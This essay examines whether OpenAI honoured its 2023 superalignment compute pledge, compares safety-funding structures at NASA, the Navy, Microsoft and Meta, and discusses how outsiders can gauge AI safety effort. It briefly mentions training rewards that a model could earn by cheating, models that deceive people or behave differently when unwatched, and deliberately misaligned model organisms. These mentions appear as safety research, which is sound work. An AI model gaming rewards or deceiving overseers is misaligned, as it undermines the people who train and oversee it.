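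A low share in the first year would be weak evidence of a broken promise. Leike had said at the start that his team still had to work out how to spend so much compute wisely, and that no existing method was ready to run at scale. The refusals are more serious because they suggest the team had experiments it wanted to run and couldn't. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

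The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never went back to work at the company, and the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. The sources' description of quarterly budgets and refused requests suggests that OpenAI never set the compute aside, and that the team still needed someone powerful to ask for it despite the public pledge.

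All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both. Leike, however, wrote publicly when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This supports the claim of a shortage, but he did not give a percentage.

A New Yorker investigation published a more precise figure in April 2026. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. This agrees with Fortune's account, though the two may share some sources, since few people would have known the number.

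It also isn't clear what the 1 to 2 percent is a share of. If the total is the compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023, the figure would fit a slow start, which Fortune's source described as one possible meaning of the pledge. If the total is all the compute OpenAI had at the time, the team would have received a larger share of the 2023 amount. The age of the chips matters too. If the team's chips were older and each did a third of the work of a newer one, 2 percent of the chips would provide only about 0.7 percent of the computing operations.

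### The end of the team

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then told the remaining members of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them internally.

OpenAI has confirmed the closure but describes it as a change in how it organises research. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike in their reply to him and called for rigorous testing and a "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read their reply as a move towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. The parts of the reply that Kahn quotes don't mention compute.

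The 2023 pledge was partly for research on "alignment problems that we don't really have yet", as Leike had put it to Wiblin. Although there are good reasons to embed safety researchers in other teams, such work is easy to postpone when they join teams with models to finish. Closing the team also made it less clear who should receive the rest of the compute.

### The reply to the senators

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. In the letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), they first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage would be.

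The question helped OpenAI by replacing superintelligence alignment with "AI safety", a much broader category. It also asked for a percentage only if the company admitted that it would not keep the promise, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a number.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by letter on 31 July, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). OpenAI said it had committed at least 20 percent of "the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years. It said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that it continued to uphold it. The passage contains no amount, schedule or list of activities. Altman posted a similar statement on social media the next day, and NDTV reproduced it.

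| Statement | 20 percent of what? | For what? | Over what period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 5 July 2023 | Compute secured "to date" | Superintelligence alignment, with a new team as the main research effort | Four years |
| Leike's interviews, summer 2023 | Compute in use and on order | The same problem, including work by other teams | Four years |
| Letter to senators, 31 July 2024 | Compute "we had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
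| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts "across the entire company" | Not stated |

OpenAI has a point that describing the pledge as 20 percent for the Superalignment team simplifies it. The company said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike said within weeks that other teams might use much of the compute. He said this long before anyone accused OpenAI of breaking its word.

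But those other teams were supposed to be working on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI had described making ChatGPT safe and preventing misuse as separate, existing work. If safety efforts across the company include ordinary product safety, which the letter doesn't specify, then the 2023 wording doesn't support the claim that the pledge was always meant to cover them. OpenAI's leaders may still have privately intended something broader.

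Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models had already become a project for many teams, with probably more than a hundred people and perhaps hundreds. His own team had about 20.

Suppose that in the first year OpenAI used 1 unit of compute, of which 0.015 went to the Superalignment team, 0.005 to other teams working on the same problem, and 0.18 to training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, testing it and watching for misuse. Research on superintelligence would have received 2 percent of the compute, but all safety work together would have received 20 percent. OpenAI could report that it had met a 20 percent target for that year without reallocating any compute. If the product work was already using 0.18 units before July 2023, the pledge would have added at most 0.02 units.

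Altman's post also broadened the promise by leaving out "we had secured". He appeared to offer a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which in the earlier example is 8 units instead of 0.2. This was probably shorthand, but news reports also described the pledge as 20 percent of the company's computing resources. Readers could easily have thought that OpenAI had reaffirmed a far larger commitment than the one in its letter.

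### Later evidence

In 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified about the company's safety teams in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Campbell's team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

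Campbell testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would disband both her team and the Superalignment team. Fortune reported the Superalignment team's closure within days, in May 2024, so May is almost certainly the right date for that closure. She also said that the company had become more focused on commercial products and that its mission would be difficult to achieve without those teams' work. The newspaper's account of her testimony includes no figure for safety compute.

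The judge in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), so the court had little reason to examine OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. Neither the verdict nor the testimony about OpenAI's safety teams is evidence of whether the company kept the pledge.

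Tech Brew reports that Altman told the New Yorker OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If safety-adjacent projects also count towards the 20 percent, the pledge becomes even easier to meet.

### Facts that would have settled the dispute

Testing Fortune's central claim would have required only the amount of compute OpenAI had secured as of 5 July 2023, including orders, and the amount the Superalignment team used in each quarter. OpenAI presumably had both figures, since it set a compute budget every quarter. It could have kept them private and published only the share of the pledged compute that the team had used in its first ten months. From a figure of, say, 4 percent, competitors would have learned very little about the size of OpenAI's computing clusters.

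Outsiders would also have needed the schedule for providing the compute to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise. An even pace over four years would require using about 21 percent of the pledged compute in the first ten months, so 4 percent would be far behind. But 4 percent would be acceptable if OpenAI had planned from the start to provide most of the compute in the final year. A record of the team's requests and the reasons for each refusal would have shown whether the team used so little because its experiments weren't ready or because executives wanted the chips for something else.

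Outsiders would need more information to check the company-wide version of the pledge: a list of the activities that count, a rule for work that serves both safety and product goals, and the amount of compute the same activities used before July 2023. Without that earlier figure, even an accurate report that safety had received the full 20 percent could describe work OpenAI would have done anyway.

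Extending the pledge from one team to the whole company also changed who could contradict OpenAI. When the compute was understood to be for one team, its members could compare what they received with what OpenAI had promised, and Fortune needed only about half a dozen people to report a shortfall. Under the company-wide version, a researcher whose request for chips was refused knows only about that request. OpenAI could answer, perhaps truthfully, that other teams had used the compute for safety. Only employees or auditors with access to every team's compute records could check that claim.

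## What each arrangement has done to safety work and accountability

OpenAI's pledge is poor evidence on whether a separate budget protects safety work, because the company apparently never set the compute aside. Other organisations have left fuller records. For decades, NASA let its programmes pay for their own safety oversight, and changed this only after losing a second space shuttle. Microsoft made security part of every product team's job, and development agencies did the same with gender equality. These arrangements can be compared by who set the safety budget, who could refuse a launch, who would notice a cut, and who answered for a failure.

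Most of these cases are known because something went wrong. A company that moved its safety staff into product teams without any harm would probably not have made the news, so the cases can't show how often an arrangement fails. Organisations also tend to restructure when their leaders, budgets or competitors change, so it is hard to tell how much the new structure affected the results.

### Shuttle managers who bought their own oversight

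The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

Part of the structural problem was how safety work was funded. NASA's centres, such as the Johnson Space Center in Houston, employed the safety engineers, and the shuttle programme paid the centres for their services. A programme's budget determined how much safety it could "buy", in the board's word. The managers who bought it also had to keep the shuttle on schedule and control its costs. The board concluded that safety staff couldn't provide independent analysis while their livelihoods depended on the programmes they oversaw.

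Suppose a programme manager pays for 50 safety engineers and has to save money. Cancelling a flight would be embarrassing, but cutting ten of the engineers might have no visible effect for years. The head of the safety office could object, but he would still depend on that manager for the other 40 salaries.

NASA had also given one official at Johnson several conflicting roles. He ran the centre's shuttle safety division, advised the shuttle programme on safety, and led a prelaunch safety review for headquarters, so his job included independently assessing his own work.

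After the foam strike, engineers asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the damage was dangerous without pictures that might have shown it. The accident investigation board thought managers should instead have had to show that the shuttle was safe. Safety staff attended the main meetings but said little, which the board attributed to a lack of expertise and resources independent of the programme. The board also thought that cost and schedule pressures could influence safety discussions "easily and unintentionally", so managers may never have knowingly traded safety for money.

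NASA had received several warnings about this arrangement. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office at headquarters but gave it no such authority, and programmes and centres still funded safety work elsewhere. In 1990, government auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The auditors called for central funding, which they thought most of NASA's safety managers favoured, but NASA did not introduce it. A 1999 review again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

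The 1986 reform gave NASA a visible safety office but did not protect the rest of its oversight from cuts. NASA reduced the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal, an aviation news site. The agency also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half, and by 2003 the shuttle programme manager had a safety staff of one. The board blamed a general drive to save money and did not claim that managers cut oversight because headquarters had its own safety office. The case therefore resembles the offsetting that a protected safety budget could cause at an AI developer, but it does not show that the office caused the cuts.

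An organisation can move money out of a separate safety budget line if the line is not ring-fenced. In March 2000, NASA presented Congress with a set of shuttle safety upgrades as part of its budget, including better landing-gear tyres and a system for monitoring the main engines. NASA planned to finish the upgrades by 2008 but rejected or postponed almost all of them, and nothing in the plan stopped it from moving the money. Because the plan was public, investigators could compare what NASA had promised with what it had done.

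### Independent money and the power to refuse

The board's main remedy was a technical authority, a group of engineers who would control the shuttle's safety requirements and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. The group would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in Warwick's report. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

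These recommendations gave the safety office both a protected budget and the power to veto launches. If it had only the budget, the office could have written better reports, but the same managers could still have ignored them. It also needed the budget to use its veto well, because it would otherwise have had to rely on the programme's own analysis when deciding whether to block a launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also recommended that NASA report to Congress every year as part of the budget review on how it was making these changes. This would give lawmakers a regular chance to notice if the agency lost interest.

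The board took the US Navy as one of its models. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that checks whether submarines can survive flooding. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive until inspectors had recertified it. Programme managers can't relax a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from the technical authority and from the organisation that checks compliance. The board considered the programme "relatively immune to budget pressures".

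The Navy's nuclear reactor programme gave responsibility for safety to the engineers who set the technical requirements, rather than to a separate oversight office, and kept those engineers independent of the managers who controlled cost and schedule. By 2003, the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. The programme's director serves at least eight years, which makes it harder for an impatient superior to replace him. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, reportedly lost most of its influence over compute once its co-leader Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work.

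This is a good record, though the Navy differed from NASA in much more than its safety funding. It ran many similar reactors for decades, while NASA had a handful of shuttles that it flew a few times a year. The board's other model, the Aerospace Corporation, is a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. It faced no cost or schedule pressure of its own. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for the launches Aerospace checked and 14.6 percent for commercial ones, but here too, other differences, such as the rockets and customers, could explain some of the gap.

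NASA's experience qualifies the argument that AI developers should charge safety costs to the teams that cause them. A training team that pays for monitoring and chooses how much to buy is in the same position as the shuttle programme. A developer could avoid this by letting the safety team set the amount of monitoring and charging the training team for it.

### NASA after Columbia

After the accident, NASA founded an engineering and safety centre with its own budget for independent tests. After some unsuccessful attempts, it also set up technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. NASA's management rules bar programmes from funding the people who hold this authority. Engineers who disagree with a decision can take a formal dissent as far as the administrator, who runs the agency.

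A launch review in June 2006 tested the new arrangement. Foam had again come off the fuel tank on the first flight after Columbia, and NASA had not redesigned some of the foam that worried its engineers. The chief engineer and the chief safety officer both recommended against launching the next flight, but the administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two officials did not press their objection. The shuttle flew and returned safely.

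Independent funding probably helped make the dissent visible, which was a clear improvement on 2003, when dissent was not. It did not give the two officials a veto, but there was no doubt that Griffin had accepted the risk. If the shuttle had been lost, he could not have said that nobody warned him.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew. This is weaker evidence for the reforms than it looks. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be

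$$\left(1-\frac{2}{113}\right)^{22} \approx 0.68$$

So there was about a two-in-three chance of the same result even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

Even with independent funding in place, NASA managers later handled problems with Boeing's Starliner capsule the way shuttle managers had handled foam. Two astronauts left for the space station in June 2024, expecting to spend eight to ten days in space. Thrusters failed on the way, NASA decided not to bring the crew home in the capsule, and they stayed in orbit for 286 days. According to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026), investigators found that managers had accepted technical problems for flight without fully understanding them.

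Staff told the investigators that managers had filtered out or dismissed unwelcome views. One person had stopped speaking up, and another complained that nobody had been held accountable 11 months after the flight. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed the agency's excessive desire for the programme to succeed, which came from wanting two companies that could carry its crews, and he promised accountability. The capsule will not carry astronauts again before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

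The kind of contract also mattered. NASA was buying a transport service from Boeing, although the capsule was still in development. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, thought this had confused responsibilities and weakened NASA's technical oversight. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel's report on 2025, which also criticised NASA for not promptly declaring the thruster failures a mishap or close call and described this as "a diffusion of safety accountability". Wattles (2026), in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*, reported that NASA had at first let the programme that oversaw Starliner investigate itself.

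Independent safety staff need access as well as money, because an AI developer could fund a safety team generously and still leave it dependent on what a product group, or a company supplying a model or data centre, chose to reveal.

The panel can notice a cut and report it. In its report on 2025, it warned that budget cuts had pushed the space station "to the brink of safe operations", and that by the end of 2026 NASA would have its smallest workforce since 1960. Separating safety funds from a programme's budget gives little protection when the government cuts the whole agency. Similarly, ring-fencing an AI safety team's budget can protect it from cuts by product managers but still leave it exposed to cuts by the chief executive.

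The panel can publish its warnings but can't enforce them. It also badly misjudged a new contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company, concluding in 1996 that the contract had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review found serious problems. More recently, the panel has seen both improvement and decline. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2025) credited NASA with "meaningful progress" on its earlier recommendations. The following year's report, whose criticisms NASA accepted, still listed technical authority and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges more than 20 years after Columbia.

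### Microsoft's security lifecycle

The best-known success of embedded safety work comes from software security. In January 2002, after worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months while its engineers looked for security flaws. In 2004 it began requiring a set of practices called the Security Development Lifecycle for most of its products.

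Engineers take security training and, before building a feature, consider how an attacker might misuse it. They then use automated tools to find common coding mistakes, and they test the finished program with malformed input. The people who write the product do most of this work, so they can remove a flaw while the design is still easy to change.

Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped to create Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, described it in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). A central security team, which they considered essential, maintained the rules, trained engineers and gave product teams an adviser. It also carried out a final security review before release, and a product that failed had to go back for more work.

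Microsoft reported that Windows Vista, the first version of Windows to go through the whole process, had 45 percent fewer known vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows XP had in its first year. Such counts depend on how many people look for flaws and how a company groups them, but security researchers had strong reasons to attack both versions, so the drop is probably not just an effect of how flaws were counted. Microsoft also improved its tools and default settings over the same years, which may explain part of the drop.

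The process had quick feedback from outsiders, which AI safety work often lacks. Outsiders regularly find software vulnerabilities, so a company that neglects security will usually learn about it within months, while the effects of cuts to alignment research may not show for years.

Microsoft did not sustain this success across the whole company. In 2014, it broke up the Trustworthy Computing group, which had led the security effort, and moved its staff into other parts of the business. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of senior US officials, among others. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, that its security culture was "inadequate", and that it had given too little priority to security investment and risk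 management. The board thought Microsoft had drifted away from Gates's 2002 instruction.

The intrusion came nine years after the reorganisation, which is too long to confidently blame one on the other. Microsoft had also become a cloud company by then, and a process designed for checking products before release may be poorly suited to protecting old keys in a service that runs continuously. The case at least shows that embedded work can decay while the written procedure remains in force.

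Microsoft responded by expanding its security effort, which it later said involved the equivalent of 34,000 engineers. It also tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals and placed deputy security chiefs in its product groups, under a central head of security. In effect, the company kept security work inside the product groups while rebuilding the central security function.

### Teams that Microsoft and Meta merged into product groups

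Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. A reorganisation in 2020 cut it from about 30 people to about seven. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported the closure in the newsletter Platformer, drawing on former employees and a recording of a 2020 meeting.

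In the recording, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that most of its members would move into product groups, where more of the responsible-AI work would now happen. This is the usual argument for embedding, and he may have been sincere. But he also gave speed as a reason for the change, saying that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The employees who remained told the reporters that they found it harder to carry out their plans.

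Microsoft replied that it had been increasing the number of people who worked on responsible AI, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules and still exists. In May 2023, Natasha Crampton, who led that office, wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Few companies have counted embedded staff so openly. The figure weakens the claim that Microsoft had abandoned the work, but it does not show how many of the 350 had the Ethics and Society team's skills, or how much of their time the rest spent on responsible AI.

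Meta made a similar change in November 2023. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company had broken up its Responsible AI team, which dated from 2019. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, and others moved to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would keep supporting this work across the company.

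The Meta team had limited independence even before the merger. Business Insider had reported that earlier layoffs left it badly depleted and that it had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could act. Moving its members closer to the products might have given them more influence. Meta published nothing that would let outsiders compare the team's work before and after the move.

At both companies, the merger coincided with a rush to release generative AI products and with wider job cuts. Leaders who wanted to move faster might have overruled a separate team just as easily. The comparison with the other cases is still useful because it shows that "embedded" can describe very different arrangements.

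| | Who set the safety budget? | Who could refuse a launch? | Who would notice a cut? | Who answered for a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NASA's shuttle, 2003** | The shuttle programme, for most oversight | Senior managers, who relied on the programme's analysis | Safety staff and outside reviewers, whose warnings NASA could ignore | On paper, the programme manager |
| **Navy submarines** | An authority separate from programme managers | The organisations that own and verify the requirements | A central organisation that checks compliance | The technical authority |
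| **Microsoft's security lifecycle** | Product groups for their engineers' time, the company for the central team | The central team, through its final review | The central team, and later outside researchers | Product groups, with executives' pay at stake from 2024 |
| **Microsoft's and Meta's merged teams** | Company and product leaders | Product leaders | Mainly the staff affected | Neither company named one person |

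In the Navy and in Microsoft's early security work, engineers handled safety as part of their ordinary jobs, and a central group could stop their work. The merged teams lost their central group, and there is no public sign that their members gained the power to stop a release. That power seems to have mattered more than where safety staff were placed in the organisation, though a few cases can't establish a general rule.

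### What safety staff describe

Interviews give a less selective picture than scandals do, because researchers can talk to people at companies that never made the news. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Much of the work began only after outside pressure, such as bad press. Many interviewees did it on top of their official jobs, and their employers often had no suitable way to measure or reward it. The interviewees wanted clearer responsibilities and support from senior leaders.

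Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). These workers struggled to win attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded measurable goals and ethics was hard to quantify, a problem much like the one Holmström and Milgrom's two-task model would predict. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the workers relied on to get things done. Raising a problem was therefore personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

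The last finding matters most for embedded staff, who may need a promotion from the manager whose launch they delay. But both studies are small, and people who agree to discuss such work may be more frustrated than their colleagues. Neither study compared matched groups of embedded and dedicated staff, and both mainly covered unfairness and similar harms in the years before companies began to worry publicly about losing control of AI agents.

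David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next without enough care. He objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge.

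Robinson worked in Safety Systems, a dedicated part of the company, so embedding can't explain his complaint. He blamed the culture. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that OpenAI's approach "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". The Columbia investigators found a similar optimism among shuttle managers, who treated each safe return as evidence that foam was harmless.

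A former OpenAI safety employee wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields, and to develop a better science of how models behave when nobody is watching before building much more capable ones. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, which use far more redundancy. He also thought he should have stayed to push for change, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible.

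OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also pointed to closer work with outside evaluators and to monitoring that catches problems earlier in training. OpenAI had put a major training run on hold that summer, which gives the reply some support. But a pause after an incident also fits Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems as they appear. He is one former employee with a strong view, and the published extracts from his essay give no figures for staff or compute. They are better evidence about how decisions felt from inside a safety team than about whether OpenAI had underfunded the team.

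### When responsibility belongs to everyone

Development agencies have spread responsibility for a goal across their whole staff for much longer than AI developers have. Governments endorsed gender mainstreaming at a United Nations conference in Beijing in 1995, which means considering how every policy and project affects women and men. Supporters feared that separate women's projects would stay small while agencies spent their main budgets for roads, farms and schools without considering women. The argument for embedding safety work in product teams is very similar.

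*Mainstreaming Gender Equality: A Road to Results or a Road to Nowhere?* (2012) reviews 26 evaluations of gender mainstreaming at aid agencies and development banks. The evaluators, from the African Development Bank, found that leaders had rarely made it a consistent priority after adopting the policy. Agencies provided too little money and too few specialists, and staff faced few consequences for ignoring the goal. Poor records also made it difficult to establish what the work had achieved. People in the field use the term "policy evaporation" for strong policy commitments that disappear before they reach projects.

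An AI engineer with a launch date and a general duty to consider safety is in much the same position as an engineer in charge of a rural road. The road engineer's managers judge her on whether the road opens on time and within budget. The policy also asks her to find out whether women will be able to use it safely, but nobody has given her a specialist, extra money or a deadline for that. If she skips the question, the road still opens and the accounts don't change.

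An aid agency doesn't normally suffer when a project fails women, whereas an AI developer can lose customers and face lawsuits after a safety failure. The comparison therefore applies best to safety work that customers don't notice.

The United Nations kept mainstreaming but in 2012 introduced common standards, under which its agencies report every year on matters such as leadership, staff training and how they track spending on gender equality. The reports made it easier to see which agencies had neglected the work. However, the agencies largely rate themselves, so a rising score may reflect better work, better paperwork or more generous scoring.

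## What outsiders can infer without a published figure

An outsider who wants to know how much an AI developer spends on safety has to work from job profiles, former employees, published research and the company's own announcements. Each source can support some conclusions, but an outsider has to know what errors it can introduce. Epoch AI's spending estimates don't help, because they have no safety category.

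### Counting people from public profiles

For its March 2026 estimate, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who do safety-related work. According to the column in Mint, such work included aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and making sure they don't send users into psychosis. The 373 people it found were about 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Almost a third of the 373, or 119 people, worked at Anthropic.

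Job titles are a poor guide to who works on safety. A "member of technical staff" might study how models deceive people, or might work on making training faster. Glass.ai included people with such general titles if they might work on safety. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, many of whom are probably not employees. Including these groups is hard to reconcile with the columnist's description of the 373 as working full time on safety, and the search may have counted some people who were not among the 11,000.

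The result therefore depends on two unknown rates. Let *f* be the fraction of the people found who really are safety staff, and *r* the fraction of all safety staff that the search found. The true number is then

$$N = \frac{373 \times f}{r}$$

If 80 percent of the 373 were safety staff and the search found half of all such staff, the true number would be about 600, or 5.4 percent of employees. If only 60 percent were safety staff but the search found 90 percent of all such staff, the true number would be about 250, or 2.3 percent. Glass.ai could estimate *f* by asking a sample of the people it found what they do. Estimating *r* is harder because it requires a more complete list, which only the developers have. The columnist accepted that the search had probably missed people.

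The developers' objection would apply even to a perfect list of safety staff, because it would leave out embedded work. About 10,600 employees at the four companies were not on Glass.ai's list. If they spent an average of 1 percent of their time on safety, they would add 106 full-time equivalents and raise the share from 3.4 to about 4.4 percent. At 5 percent, or two hours in a 40-hour week, they would add more than 500, which exceeds the number of people Glass.ai found, and the share would be about 8 percent. The companies could learn whether the average is closer to 1 or 5 percent by surveying a few hundred of their own staff.

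Anthropic later gave an example of work that such a search would miss. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and graders it uses to train models, faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments in use, a freeze that lasted about a month. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, while other teams rebuilt the review system. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. An engineer who spent April fixing those rewards was doing safety work, but her public profile would probably still list her job as building training tasks.

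A headcount also doesn't measure what the staff achieve. The columnist mentions that at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000 people, a core team of roughly a dozen did most of the protein-folding work that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize.

The estimate would be more useful if Glass.ai repeated it every March with the same rules. Many of the errors would then be similar each year, so a fall at Anthropic from 119 to, say, 60 would be worth asking about. But as with any count of dedicated staff, a reorganisation could cause that fall even if the work stayed the same.

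### What former employees can count

Former employees can count safety staff from what they know of their colleagues' work, without guessing from job titles. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports one such count, given in August 2024 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. He said that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, only about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record, but the comments quoted in the article include no figure for safety staff.

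Kokotajlo's count covered only people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful systems, and OpenAI had many others working on the safety of its existing models. He had left in April, so he must have relied partly on what former colleagues told him. He seems to have counted how many of an original group were left, which would exclude anyone OpenAI had hired since. The group was also small enough that three departures would be a tenth of the total.

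Some of the people who stayed had moved to other teams after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, and Kokotajlo said they could work on similar projects there. Someone counting by team would have recorded them as lost to safety research. Kokotajlo counted by subject, which is closer to what an outsider wants to know, but this requires inside knowledge that soon goes out of date.

Other departing employees give no numbers. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to the column in Mint. His statement is a good reason to ask how Anthropic makes decisions, but it isn't evidence that the company had cut his team's staff or compute. Colleagues who felt no such pressure also had less reason to write about it.

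### Counting publications

Research output is easier to collect than staff lists because developers publish it themselves. One informal analysis covered 59 research posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The analyst used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's research over time.

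The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. This is the opposite of what Anthropic's reputation would suggest. But the 90 percent confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the results don't support a firm ranking.

The data also has simpler problems. Anthropic publishes many of its safety articles on a separate website for alignment research, which the analysis left out. Google DeepMind's index includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share of the total. OpenAI seems to put only its more important work on its blog. The analysis counted a DeepMind paper and an OpenAI blog post as one item each, although the paper may describe a small experiment and the post a year's work by a large team.

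Rounding can distort the shares too. If the language model gave each of ten titles a 40 percent chance of being about safety, the best guess would be that four of them were, but the count after rounding would be zero.

The most serious difficulty is that developers rarely publish methods that would help competitors improve their best models, but can often share safety research without much commercial harm. Suppose a developer completes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects in a year, and publishes 15 of the first and 5 of the second. Safety is 20 percent of its research but 75 percent of its publications. The next year it does the same research, but its marketing staff want to promote a coding product, so it publishes 20 capability projects instead of 5. Safety's share of publications falls to 43 percent. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, which said much more about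 products such as Claude Code in 2025 than in 2023.

Secrecy can also hide safety work. A developer might keep a study of its safeguards private because attackers could use it, and outsiders would then undercount the developer's research on the defences it considers most important.

An earlier survey of the same three companies asked which subjects they studied, a question that publications can answer better. It sorted 80 papers on safe AI development, published between January 2022 and July 2024, into nine approaches. It also considered whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful, since these incentives might lead the company to do more of it later. Three areas had few or no papers and seemed unlikely to attract much more interest:

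- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so that they can study how this happens
- multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when several AI systems interact
- safety by design, which means building systems whose structure makes them safe

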